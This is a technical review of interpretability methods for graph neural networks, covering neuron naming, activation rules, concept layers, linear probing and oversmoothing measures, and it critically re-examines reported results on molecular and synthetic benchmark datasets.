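The molecule 4-nitroaniline has ten atoms apart from its hydrogens. Six carbons form a ring. Carbon C1 holds the nitrogen of an amino group, and C4, on the opposite side, holds a nitro group, which is a nitrogen with two oxygens. Suppose a neuron has the following (invented) activations, which add up to 8:

| Atoms | C1 | C4 | Two oxygens | C3 and C5 | C2 and C6 | Two nitrogens |
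|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at each | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

"Carbon next to nitrogen" fits C1 and C4. The simpler concept "next to nitrogen" also fits the two oxygens. The scores depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Active atoms | "Carbon next to nitrogen" | "Next to nitrogen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | C1, C4 | 2/2 × 5/8 = 0.625 | 2/4 × 5/8 = 0.313 |
| 0.7 | C1, C4, oxygens | 2/4 × 5/8 = 0.313 | 4/4 × 7/8 = 0.875 |
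| 0 | C1, C4, oxygens, C3, C5 | 2/6 × 5/8 = 0.208 | 4/6 × 7/8 = 0.583 |

With the threshold fixed at 1.5, the neuron would get the name "carbon next to nitrogen". When the threshold can vary, that concept scores 0.625 and "next to nitrogen" scores 0.875, so the neuron gets the second name. The two concepts would be tied on IoU alone, since each reaches 1 at its own best threshold. Neither name reflects that the neuron is 50% more active at the carbon with the amino group than at the one with the nitro group, although that difference reaches the output and may affect the prediction.

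### What single neurons detected

Xuanyuan and colleagues trained classifiers with two or three layers of 64 neurons on four datasets and named the neurons of the last layer. On MUTAG, neuron 0 responded to carbon rings and neuron 50 to NO₂. Neuron 28 responded to atoms that are neither fluorine nor chlorine and have exactly one carbon neighbour. At least three neurons detected the whole NO₂ group, with slightly different formulas, and some of them look redundant.

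On Reddit-Binary, where the nodes are users in a discussion thread, neuron 46 responded to users more than one step away from a highly connected user. On IMDB-Binary, where the task is to predict a film genre from a graph of actors, neuron 21 responded to nodes with at most seven neighbours and counted towards "action", while neuron 12 responded to nodes with at most five neighbours and counted towards "romance".

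Many IMDB neurons had a perfect score of 1. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, most scores were around 0.5, including those of the neurons with the most influence on the output. A neuron scores 0.5 if, for example, both factors are about 0.7. Its name then doesn't cover around 30% of its activation, which is a lot for an important neuron.

These classifiers sum each neuron's activations over all nodes and apply a single linear layer, so a neuron's contribution to a class's score is its summed activation times its weight for that class. To explain a class, Xuanyuan and colleagues list the concepts of the neurons with a positive weight for it. But with two classes, a neuron affects the prediction only through the difference between its two weights. A neuron with a weight of 0.9 for romance and 0.8 for action would appear on both lists but only slightly favour romance. They found neurons with positive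 weights for both genres on the IMDB dataset. Their separate importance measure, the variance of a neuron's contributions across the classes, handles this better because it is low when those contributions are similar.

The MUTAG dataset used here is the original set of aromatic nitro compounds, which is smaller than the dataset Ying and colleagues used under the same name. Nearly every molecule in it has a carbon ring and an NO₂ group, whether or not it is mutagenic, so the presence of either can't separate the classes. The carbon-ring neurons typically had much larger weights than the others. Since the model sums over atoms, their activations may reflect the number of ring atoms, which varies between molecules.

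When Xuanyuan and colleagues trained networks for between 1 and 400 epochs (passes through the training data), longer training generally lowered the average score in the last layer, making the neurons harder to name. On MUTAG, the networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy, but the concepts fitted one of them significantly better. Xuanyuan and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The results also suggest that a high score is weak evidence of learning, so the random-weight control would be a useful check.

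In networks with ten layers, the average score fell with depth. Xuanyuan and colleagues suspect a link to oversmoothing, in which the embeddings of different nodes become too similar. The concept lists may be an equally important cause, because none of the simple concepts describes anything more than two steps away. A neuron in layer 7 can respond to structure seven steps away, which the search could not describe.

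### Rules over several neurons

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues start with a simpler threshold, counting a neuron as active at a node if its activation is above zero. Their networks have three graph convolutional layers of 20 neurons each, so every node has a code of 20 ones and zeros per layer. An activation rule is a set of neurons from one layer together with a class, for example "neurons 1 and 6 active → class 1". A graph supports this rule if the network predicts class 1 and both neurons are active at the same node, regardless of the state of the other 18 neurons.

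Twenty neurons can form about a million different sets, and many of these are nearly redundant. The method chooses among them by how surprising they are. It starts from a background model that assigns a probability to each neuron being active at each node. The model accounts for how often each neuron is active and how many neurons each node activates, and otherwise assumes as little as possible. The information in a rule is the sum of $-\log_2 P$ over its neurons, taken at the most surprising node of each supporting graph.

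In the paper's toy example, a rule with two neurons has two supporting graphs. The probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.35 in one graph and 1.00 and 0.47 in the other, which together give about 3.1 bits of information. The method divides this total by a length penalty, 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2, to get about 1.4. It then subtracts the same measure for graphs of the other class, which is zero here.

After picking the best rule, the method sets the probabilities that the rule covers to 1. Picking the same rule again would add no information, so the next rule has to describe something else. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues extracted up to ten rules per layer and class, which took between three minutes and two and a half days per dataset.

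To test whether the rules cover the network's behaviour, they trained a decision tree to reproduce its predictions from only the number of nodes that satisfy each rule. The tree agreed with the network on 98% of the test graphs for a synthetic dataset and on 86–96% for five real ones. The 87% agreement on the mutagenicity data is impressive because the larger class makes up 55% of the molecules. The 96% on the AIDS data is less impressive because 80% of the molecules belong to one class.

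First-layer rules tended to hold at more nodes per graph than later ones, probably because they capture common facts about a node's direct neighbours. Rules from later layers separated the classes better. On four of the six datasets, some rules separated them very well, and these came from the last layer.

A list of active neurons is still not a description, so a second search looks for properties of the nodes that satisfy the rule. One version uses numerical properties such as a node's degree or the number of triangles it belongs to. The other looks for a subgraph that is common around these nodes and rare elsewhere, within as many steps as the layer can see. Both rank descriptions by weighted relative accuracy,

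$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = P(\text{description})\,\big(P(\text{rule} \mid \text{description}) - P(\text{rule})\big),$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the two coincide exactly and cover half of the examples.

In the synthetic dataset, BA2, each graph contains either a ring of five nodes or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The description of one second-layer rule was "has three neighbours", with a WRAcc of 0.2475. A third-layer rule matched a bottom corner of the house, described as a node with two neighbours that is not in a triangle but has a neighbour in one. This description had a WRAcc of 0.24. On the mutagenicity data, the subgraphs included a nitrogen with two oxygens, a nitrogen with two hydrogens and a group of six carbons, all fragments of structures that chemists associate with toxicity.

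### The claimed gain in fidelity

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also used the rules to explain single predictions, by marking the nodes that satisfy a rule, with or without their surroundings. They claim "up to 200% improvement in fidelity" over existing methods. The baseline is the best of four methods: a gradient method, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer. In the text, they report average gains of 231% and 207%, depending on whether fidelity measures the fall in probability or the number of changed predictions. These look like ratios rather than increases, since the published scores are roughly 2.2 to 2.3 times the best baseline, an increase of around 125–130%.

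The size of the explanation accounts for much of this. For the protein dataset, the best mask removed 59% of the graph, and for BA2, some masks removed 99%. Limiting the rule masks to ten edges gives a fairer comparison, since the strongest baselines removed at least as much:

| Fall in probability | Best rule mask | Rule mask with ten edges | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD (proteins) | 0.540 | 0.296 | 0.233 |
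| Proteins | 0.362 | 0.092 | 0.096 |
| BA2 | 0.353 | 0.220 | 0.206 |
| Aids | 0.175 | 0.160 | 0.089 |
| BBBP (blood-brain barrier) | 0.362 | 0.304 | 0.212 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.582 | 0.458 | 0.293 |

The average advantage is now about 35%, and on Proteins it disappears. Even this comparison favors the rules, because Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues picked the rule for each mask by its fidelity, the same measure they report. When they kept only the explanation instead of removing it, GNNExplainer did better on most datasets, though its masks often kept about half of the graph. The rules seem good at finding parts of a graph that a prediction depends on, but less good at finding parts that are sufficient for it.

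### Whether the names fit the computation

The house rule shows that a near-perfect match can give the wrong name. The nodes of BA2 have no input features to tell them apart, so message passing can't detect triangles. Two separate triangles and a ring of six nodes give the same embedding at every node, because each node has two neighbours, each of those has two neighbours, and so on. The neurons in the rule must therefore respond to something that accompanies the triangle in this dataset, most likely the pattern of degrees around the node. The search returned triangles because they were on its list. Running the network on graphs with the same degrees but no triangle would reveal the mistake.

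A missing concept causes the opposite problem. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape", which makes little sense until one sees the vertical rails in the images. Their dataset had no label for rails. The MUTAG list similarly has no concept for rings, and the name "carbon ring" comes from people looking at the highlighted atoms. On IMDB-Binary, the list contained only degrees, so every neuron had to get a name about degrees. The perfect scores still show that degrees were enough to predict when those neurons are active.

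Longer formulas match neurons more closely, up to a point. In the image classifier, one neuron's label changed from "bullring" (IoU 0.05) to a list of sports fields (IoU 0.17). Over all neurons, allowing ten concepts instead of one raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Each extra "or" also makes it easier for a formula to fit chance patterns in the data, so it makes sense to compute the final score on graphs that the search has not used.

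Thresholds also affect names outside the ten-atom example. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) lowered the threshold for neurons in image classifiers and got more names for colours and fewer for objects. The paper's explanation is that a neuron can recognise different concepts at different activation levels. But not every level has its own concept, because low activations often get generic labels such as "sky or blue" that most neurons share, according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which also ran the method on randomly initialised networks. This is a concern for activation rules, which treat an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 10.

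All of this assumes that neurons are the right unit. One reason to think so is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. But when Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand, 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The house rule needed six of the layer's 20 neurons and the corresponding ring rule needed ten, which suggests that these networks spread a property over several neurons. Pertl and colleagues measured such sharing directly. One could test the assumption by running the concept search on random directions in the same embedding space. If those directions scored as high as the neurons, the neurons would have no special status.

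### Concepts as groups of nodes

Some later methods build explanations from units other than neurons. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) clusters similar node embeddings, treats each cluster as a concept and builds rules for the classes from these concepts. *LogicXGNN* (2025) also produces rules for whole classes, by training a decision tree on yes-or-no properties of the hidden layers. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, object that the subgraphs behind such rules can contain details specific to single nodes. For each prediction of a simplified type of GNN, they compute a minimal set of node features that is enough to preserve the prediction, and they derive the rules from those sets.

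Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, change the network itself. After each round of message passing, their layer applies a scaled softmax that pushes each node's vector towards a simple code, and nodes with the same code form a concept. The next layer takes as input a mixture of these codes and the ordinary embeddings or, in the "pure" version, the codes alone. It weights neighbours by a mixture of the graph structure and attention between their codes. Training sets the balance in both mixtures, with a penalty that encourages the network to use the codes and attention.

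On a mutagenicity dataset, the new network was 77.4% accurate and the pure version 77.7%, compared with 75.6% for a GCN. Magister and Liò conclude that this degree of interpretability does not require giving up accuracy. However, they had added the same softmax to the GCN to extract concepts from it, so the comparison does not show how accurate an ordinary GCN would have been. They also trained a decision tree to predict a molecule's label from the number of nodes with each concept in the last layer. The tree was right for 71.7% of molecules with the new network and 72.5% with the GCN, so the new design did not give more informative concepts at that layer.

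The attention weights are harder to use as explanations than the design suggests. In one example, a node at the bottom of a house had three neighbours with the same code, so changing the attention among them would not have changed what their codes contributed. Attention also made up only 10% of the mixture in that layer. The weights still looked sensible, because most of the attention went to the two neighbours within the house.

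The main advantage is that researchers can now inspect concepts in every layer. Magister and Liò used this to re-examine the effect of long training on a synthetic task in which the network had to find rings attached to a tree. After about 1,500 epochs, the first layer's concepts suddenly became much less useful for predicting the label, while those of the other layers stayed informative and accuracy kept rising. This only partly supports Xuanyuan and colleagues' finding, because they saw the decline in the last layer and measured how well neurons match descriptions.

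Magister and Liò found the NO₂ group as a concept in layer 2 of the three-layer mutagenicity network, but not in layer 3. They suggest that layer 3's larger receptive field obscures such a small structure. But layer 3 may still contain the information without having a separate code for NO₂. A linear probe on that layer's embeddings could test whether the information is still there.

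## Probing motif, molecule and node classifiers layer by layer

Linear probes can detect a property that has no neuron or code of its own. In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) were among the first to use them on GNNs. They froze six networks trained to predict a molecule's HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between its highest occupied and lowest empty electron orbitals. They fitted probes for properties outside the training task, including atom counts, functional groups, three-dimensional shape, smell and toxicity. Two of the networks, a GCN and a GIN, use ordinary message passing. The other four are graph transformers, which use attention between all pairs of atoms, bonded or not.

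### Chemical properties in trained and untrained networks

For functional groups, the score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random molecule with the group above a random molecule without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also ran the random-weight control. These are the averages over ten groups and ring types:

| Network | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
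| GCN | 0.925 | 0.905 |
| GIN | 0.799 | 0.897 |
| Graphormer | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| GRPE | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| GraphGPS | 0.971 | 0.981 |
| TokenGT | 0.993 | 0.963 |

The control shows that training improved only two of the six networks and made GIN much worse. Without it, the left column would suggest that most of them had learned a lot of chemistry. Even the sum of the raw input features over all atoms scores 0.844, partly because those features include whether an atom is in a ring.

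Three-dimensional shape gave a different result. The score for numerical properties is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the probe}}{\text{variance of the property}}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. Training raised the average shape score from −0.28 to 0.42 in Graphormer, from 0.19 to 0.61 in GRPE and from 0.08 to 0.59 in TokenGT, although none of the networks received atom positions as input. GraphGPS scored 0.54 with random weights and 0.51 after training. The trained GIN scored −139, which means the probe's predictions were wildly wrong on new molecules and is little evidence of what the embeddings contain.

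In a GCN and in GraphGPS, functional groups were much easier to read from the first layer than from the input. The middle layers preserved this, and the score declined towards the output. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in the training task. Residual connections reduced this decline. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in a nine-layer network that does use atom positions. Balanced accuracy for hydroxyl groups was 99.8% in the first layer and lower in the last. Only fluorine's score stayed flat, since the atom type alone identifies it.

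This makes sense because a nitrogen atom's receptive field includes both oxygens of its nitro group after one step, so later layers can only preserve or obscure information about that group. It also fits Magister and Liò's observation that the NO₂ concept disappeared between layers 2 and 3.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues then tried to isolate a single functional group by deleting it from a set of molecules, filling the open bonds with hydrogen and comparing the embeddings before and after. For the nitro group, the differences pointed in similar directions, and one axis captured more than half of the variance. However, each deletion also removed three heavy atoms, two of them oxygens, so the shared direction may partly reflect size or oxygen content. Replacing the nitro group with a carboxyl group, which has the same number of heavy atoms and oxygens, would be a stricter test.

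Outside chemistry, probes usually test for properties from graph theory. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning*, tested nine methods on six datasets of citations, social networks, proteins and molecules, but probed only the final embeddings. One probe predicts which of two nodes is more central, another reconstructs the distance between nodes, and a third compares similarities between whole graphs. As a control, they used a network that ignores the edges.

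On Cora, the centrality probe scored 75.1% for GAT and 57.4% for the control, and GAT was also the most accurate classifier. But on Flickr, the control scored 23.1% on the same two-way choice, where guessing would be right about half the time, so it is unclear what the score measures there. The apparent agreement between probe scores and accuracy can also rest on little data. On MUTAG, most of the accuracies are multiples of 1/39, which suggests a test set of 39 molecules, of which the GCN classified two more correctly than GAT.

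### Squares in the Grid-House task

A molecule classifier could solve its task in many ways, so it isn't obvious which properties its layers should contain. Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, therefore built a task with a known solution. Their Grid-House dataset has 2,000 random graphs with motifs attached. Graphs in the negative class have either a 3 × 3 grid or a five-node house, and those in the positive class have both. Longa and colleagues had found lazy classifiers on a dataset of the same design.

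The random part contains no squares (cycles of four nodes), so all squares come from the motifs. A house has one, a grid has four, and a graph with both has five. Counting squares and checking for five would solve the task, and Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues predicted that the networks would do this.

They trained a GCN with four message-passing layers, a GIN with two and a GAT with three, each followed by pooling and two or three dense layers. They ran each model 20 times and probed only the most accurate run, which had a test accuracy of 0.90 for the GCN, 1.00 for the GIN and 0.97 for the GAT. The probe scores therefore describe successful networks, and a typical run may look different.

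A probe for a property of the whole graph needs an input of fixed size, but before pooling, the number of node embeddings varies from graph to graph. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues sorted each graph's node embeddings by norm, from largest to smallest, and joined them into one long vector, padded with zeros for smaller graphs. Because of the sorting, the order in which the software stores the nodes has no effect. But the same position in the vector can hold a grid corner in one graph and a node of the random part in another, which makes it harder for a linear probe to find a motif.

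These are the R² scores after pooling, for the models without extra regularisation. A dash means that the probe did not converge.

| Network and layer | Squares | Triangles | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, pooled | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GCN, first dense layer | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| GCN, second dense layer | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| GCN, third dense layer | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| GIN, pooled | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
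| GIN, first dense layer | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| GIN, second dense layer | 0.88 | 0.11 | — |
| GAT, pooled | 0.87 | 0.89 | — |
| GAT, first dense layer | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| GAT, second dense layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The number of squares has the highest score in every row except GAT's pooled layer, where triangles are slightly ahead. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues take this as confirmation of their prediction. They also report that penalising large weights makes squares easier to read, while dropout makes them harder to read. That holds for the GCN, whose best score for squares rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with the penalty and fell to 0.74 with dropout, but not for the GIN, whose best score fell from 0.93 to 0.89 with the penalty and stayed at 0.93 with dropout.

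### Counting squares or spotting the grid

The squares score is less impressive than it looks, because the number of squares is closely tied to the label. If the classes are balanced and half of the negative graphs have a grid, then a quarter of all graphs have 1 square, a quarter have 4 and half have 5. This gives a mean of 3.75 and a variance of 2.69.

Now take a predictor that knows only the label. For the positive class it answers 5, which is always right. For the negative class its best answer is 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4, which is off by 1.5 every time. Its mean squared error is therefore ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, and

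$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1.125}{2.69} = 0.58.$$

A layer that encodes only the answer to the classification task could therefore reach 0.58 for squares. GAT's dense layers are only slightly higher, at 0.64 and 0.63.

Most of the other scores are well above it, so the label alone can't account for them. But counting is still not the only explanation. Consider a predictor that knows only whether the graph contains a grid. Without a grid it answers 1, which is correct. With a grid it answers 4.67, the average of the remaining graphs, and is never off by more than 0.67. Its R² is 0.94, higher than any score in the table. The same calculation for triangles, which occur only in the house, gives the following comparison:

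| What the predictor knows | R² for squares | R² for triangles |
|---|---|---|
| The class label | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Whether there is a grid | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Whether there is a house | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Both motifs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GIN's first dense layer, with 0.93 and 0.89, seems to separate all three kinds of graph. Its second dense layer, with 0.88 and 0.11, is close to the grid's row. This layer must still hold information about more than the grid, since the network classifies every test graph correctly, but it seems to have discarded much of what distinguished the house. Either layer could produce these values without containing a count.

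Theory also gives a reason to doubt the counting explanation. As with triangles, message passing gives the same embeddings for two separate squares and a ring of eight nodes if the nodes have identical inputs, so a network of this kind can't count squares in general. It can recognise a grid from its pattern of degrees, such as a centre with at least four neighbours. Testing graphs with other combinations of motifs would help to distinguish the two explanations. Two houses have 2 squares and two grids have 8, so a layer that counts squares should place the two houses between a house and a grid, and the two grids beyond all the training graphs.

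Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.992 between a model's accuracy and its best probe score. Because squares and labels are not independent, a more accurate model will usually have a higher squares score whatever strategy it uses, so this correlation is not strong evidence for the counting strategy.

### Average degree in ClinTox

The second dataset, ClinTox, has 1,491 drug compounds with labels for toxicity. The best model was a GIN with five message-passing layers and a test accuracy of 0.93. This is not much of an achievement, as fewer than one in ten of the compounds are toxic and a model that called everything harmless would also be right more than 90% of the time. The probes gave these R² scores:

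| Layer | Number of atoms | Average path length | Average degree | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Message passing 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Message passing 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | — | — |
| Pooled | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| First dense layer | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Second dense layer | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Third dense layer | 0.04 | 0.04 | — | 0.07 |

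The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, and it tends to be higher in graphs with well-connected nodes. Average degree is the easiest property to read after pooling. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues connect average degree to valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, and argue that atoms with high valency are less compatible with living systems. They conclude that the probe results match what chemists know about toxicity.

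That interpretation has a problem. A connected molecule with $n$ atoms and $r$ independent rings has $n - 1 + r$ bonds, so its average degree is

$$\frac{2(n-1+r)}{n} = 2 + \frac{2(r-1)}{n}.$$

A molecule with 20 atoms has an average degree of 1.9 if it has no rings and 2.2 if it has three. Average degree therefore measures how many rings a molecule has for its size. Valency has little effect on it, because a double bond counts as one edge.

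The probe for average degree fails in the fifth message-passing layer but scores 0.81 on the pooled vector. Pooling only combines numbers that the fifth layer already contains, so it can't have created the information. More likely, the probe failed on the fifth layer because its input vector was too long. With 64 neurons, a molecule of 25 atoms produces 1,600 numbers, more than there are molecules in the dataset. Alain and Bengio warned that probes with so many inputs can overfit, and they suggested pooling as one of the remedies.

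The near-perfect scores for the number of atoms have a simpler cause. Larger molecules need less padding, so a probe can infer a molecule's size from the number of zeros at the end. Probes would probably score similarly on a network with random weights, but Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues report no random-weight control for any of their models.

Probes can still detect squares in the final layer for Grid-House, but for ClinTox every final-layer score is close to zero or missing. If toxicity predictions rose or fell steadily with average degree, probes should still recover some information about average degree from the layer that produces those predictions. The network may use average degree in combination with other properties, but the probes provide no evidence of that.

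### Oversmoothing

Readability can also decline with depth because of oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging over neighbours makes the node embeddings more alike. In the path of four nodes, the values after ten layers are about 0.216, 0.207, 0.193 and 0.184. They are still in the right order, but the gap between the two ends has shrunk from 1 to 0.03, so a little noise would hide it.

Some smoothing is useful when neighbours usually belong to the same class, because averaging removes individual noise and brings the members of a class together. Smoothing becomes harmful when it also starts to merge the classes. *Position* (2026), which argues that this problem is less serious than its reputation suggests, describes an early demonstration by Li and colleagues from 2018. Repeated graph convolutions on a small social network first separated the groups better and then collapsed them.

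Researchers usually measure smoothness from the geometry of the embeddings. One common measure is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the differences across edges. In a version that does not depend on the overall scale of the embeddings, it is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{(u,v)} \big\| h_u/\sqrt{d_u} - h_v/\sqrt{d_v} \big\|^2}{\sum_v \|h_v\|^2},$$

where the upper sum runs over edges and $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$, counting an added edge to itself. The mean average distance (MAD) compares nodes whether or not they share an edge. It is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. Both approach zero as the embeddings become smooth.

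Researchers dispute whether these measures capture the problem. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) shows that performance can drop at around ten layers while energy measures stay the same. It recommends the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions the embeddings still span, because it falls along with performance.

Others doubt that trained networks have to oversmooth. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) points out that the proofs of collapse rely on restrictive assumptions, and it cites experiments in which only networks with frozen weights collapsed. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (2025) tested an extreme case by giving every node the same input vector. GCNs still reached at least 91.3% of their normal performance, because their aggregation depends on node degrees, which makes the nodes different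 again. The other architectures tested did not recover, so smoothness alone does not determine what a trained network can do.

### Probe entropy in node classifiers

Bao, Gonzàlez I Català and Liò (2026), in *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy*, use probes to tell useful smoothing from harmful smoothing. They freeze a trained node classifier and fit a separate linear probe for the class label at the input and after each layer. Besides the probe's accuracy, they record how uncertain it is. Suppose there are $C$ classes and a layer's probe gives a node the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$. The normalised entropy for that node is

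$$H = \sum_{c} p_c \log_C \frac{1}{p_c}.$$

The normalized entropy of a probe's prediction is 1 when all classes are equally likely and 0 when one class gets all the probability. On Cora, which has seven classes, a probe that gives 90% to one class and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.26. A probe that splits its probability equally between two classes has an entropy of 0.36. The layer's score is the average over all test nodes and, unlike accuracy, doesn't require their labels.

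Bao and colleagues trained four-layer GCNs and GATs on 12 datasets with between 890 and 34,493 nodes. In the GCNs, the effect of message passing varied across datasets. On Cora, it increased probe accuracy and lowered entropy. On Amazon-Ratings, a network of products, it made little difference. On Roman-Empire, where the nodes are words from an encyclopedia article and the classes are grammatical roles, it lowered accuracy and raised entropy. The Dirichlet energy fell sharply on all three.

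They then compared each measure's change from input to final layer with the change in probe accuracy, across the 24 combinations of dataset and architecture. The group distance ratio in this table compares distances between classes with distances within them.

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe entropy | −0.67 | −0.71 |
| Dirichlet energy | −0.07 | −0.27 |
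| MAD | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Group distance ratio | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for probe entropy, but neither does for Dirichlet energy or MAD. This is good evidence that these two geometric measures are poor guides to whether smoothing helps. However, the comparison is biased towards entropy because the same probe produces both the entropy and the accuracy, and a badly fitted probe would tend to be both uncertain and inaccurate.

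Part of the improvement after the first layer could also come from the drop in dimension. On Cora, the input has 1,433 numbers per node and the hidden layers have 32, so a probe on a hidden layer has fewer weights to fit from the 140 labelled nodes. Repeating the probes on a network that transforms each node in the same way but ignores the edges would show how much of the improvement is due to message passing.

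In the second experiment, Bao and colleagues examined two possible causes of a network's failure, oversmoothing and heterophily. Heterophily means that edges mostly join nodes of different classes, so even one round of averaging mixes information from different classes. They generated graphs with 500 nodes and ten classes. In the high-homophily graphs, 86.5% of edges joined nodes of the same class, compared with 11.0% in the low-homophily graphs. They trained GCNs and GATs at eight depths from 2 to 20 layers, with five runs each.

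Entropy rose after the first layer in all 80 runs on the low-homophily graphs, regardless of depth. On the high-homophily graphs, it fell after the first layer in all 20 runs with two or four layers, but rose in deeper networks, where final accuracy also declined. The proposed test is to train a shallow network and a deep one. If entropy rises immediately in both, the aggregation does not suit the labels, and if it rises only in the deep one, that network has too many layers.

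The test seems useful for choosing between these two remedies, but "oversmoothing" may be the wrong name for the second problem. In a ten-layer network, entropy was already higher after the first layer, when each node had averaged over its neighbours only once, whereas a four-layer network trained on the same graphs benefited from that step. Repeated averaging can't explain a difference that appears after one round, so the first layer's weights must differ. Deep networks may train badly, perhaps because later layers pass back a poor training signal.

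Entropy is less reliable for individual nodes, because it is also low when a probe is confident but wrong. Bao and colleagues measured the correlation across layers between a node's entropy and the probe's loss of confidence in the true class. In four-layer GCNs, the correlation averaged 0.63 on the eight homophilous datasets and 0.13 on the four heterophilous ones. For four-layer GATs on the artificial low-homophily graphs, it was −0.27. Their suggested future application, stopping the computation early for nodes with low entropy, would therefore be risky on heterophilous graphs.

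### Encoded or used

All these results measure what a linear model can read from a layer. The main objection to probing is that the network may not use what the probe finds. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues argue instead that if a property can be predicted from a classifier's embeddings, it must be useful for the classification. The untrained networks are a clear counterexample. A GCN with random weights has not been trained for any task, but a probe can still predict functional groups from its embeddings with an AUC of 0.905.

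Training can also make a property readable to a probe just because the property correlates with the label. Researchers have four main replies to this objection, each addressing only part of it.

A random-weight control repeats the probe on an untrained copy of the network to rule out properties that the architecture provides by itself. In *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026), a linear probe for antibiotic activity had an average precision of 0.159 on the trained embeddings, compared with 0.082 on those of an untrained copy and 0.112 on 217 standard chemical descriptors. Training clearly made activity easier to predict from the embeddings, but this doesn't show that a later layer uses that information, which could be a by-product of training.

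A plain random network differs from a trained one in many ways at once. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) separates these differences in image networks by copying one property of a trained layer at a time, such as the singular vectors of its weights or how often its neurons are active, onto a random layer. It then measures how well a linear model can reconstruct the layer's input from its output. Copying the singular vectors improved the reconstruction in 11 of 13 models. The same approach would work for a GNN, and it could show whether the trained weights improve a probe through the directions they select or only through their scale.

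**Control tasks.** A flexible probe may learn a property itself when the layer does not represent it in any convenient form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with random labels. They assign one label to each word type, so that every occurrence of the word has the same label, and train a second probe to predict these. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

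$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

For atoms, one could give a random label to each combination of element and number of neighbours. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real property and 90% on the random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy would be weak evidence that the layer encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

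Low selectivity can also come from the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a language model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially. If the probe alone had been memorising the labels, changing the model should have made no difference. In a GNN, an early layer that preserves each atom's identity makes random labels easy to learn, while a smoothed layer makes them hard. Selectivity could therefore rise with depth even as the layers lose information.

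*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which studies a model that generates molecules, adds a baseline that is easy to apply to any molecular GNN. It runs the same linear probe on standard chemical fingerprints, without the model, and excludes any descriptor that directly contains the target. For crystals, *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) uses a baseline based only on chemical composition. Probe scores show that a layer encodes structure beyond what these baselines capture only if the layer outperforms them.

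**Limits on the probe.** Another way to keep the probe from computing the property itself is to allow only linear probes. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows the risk of using more powerful ones. It first removes from the embeddings everything that a molecule's composition can linearly predict. Boosted decision trees, a flexible nonlinear method, could still recover average atomic mass with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95, although mass depends only on composition. The paper treats these scores as misleading. But linear removal leaves nonlinear traces behind, and the network's own later layers are nonlinear too, so a linear probe may miss information that the next layer can use.

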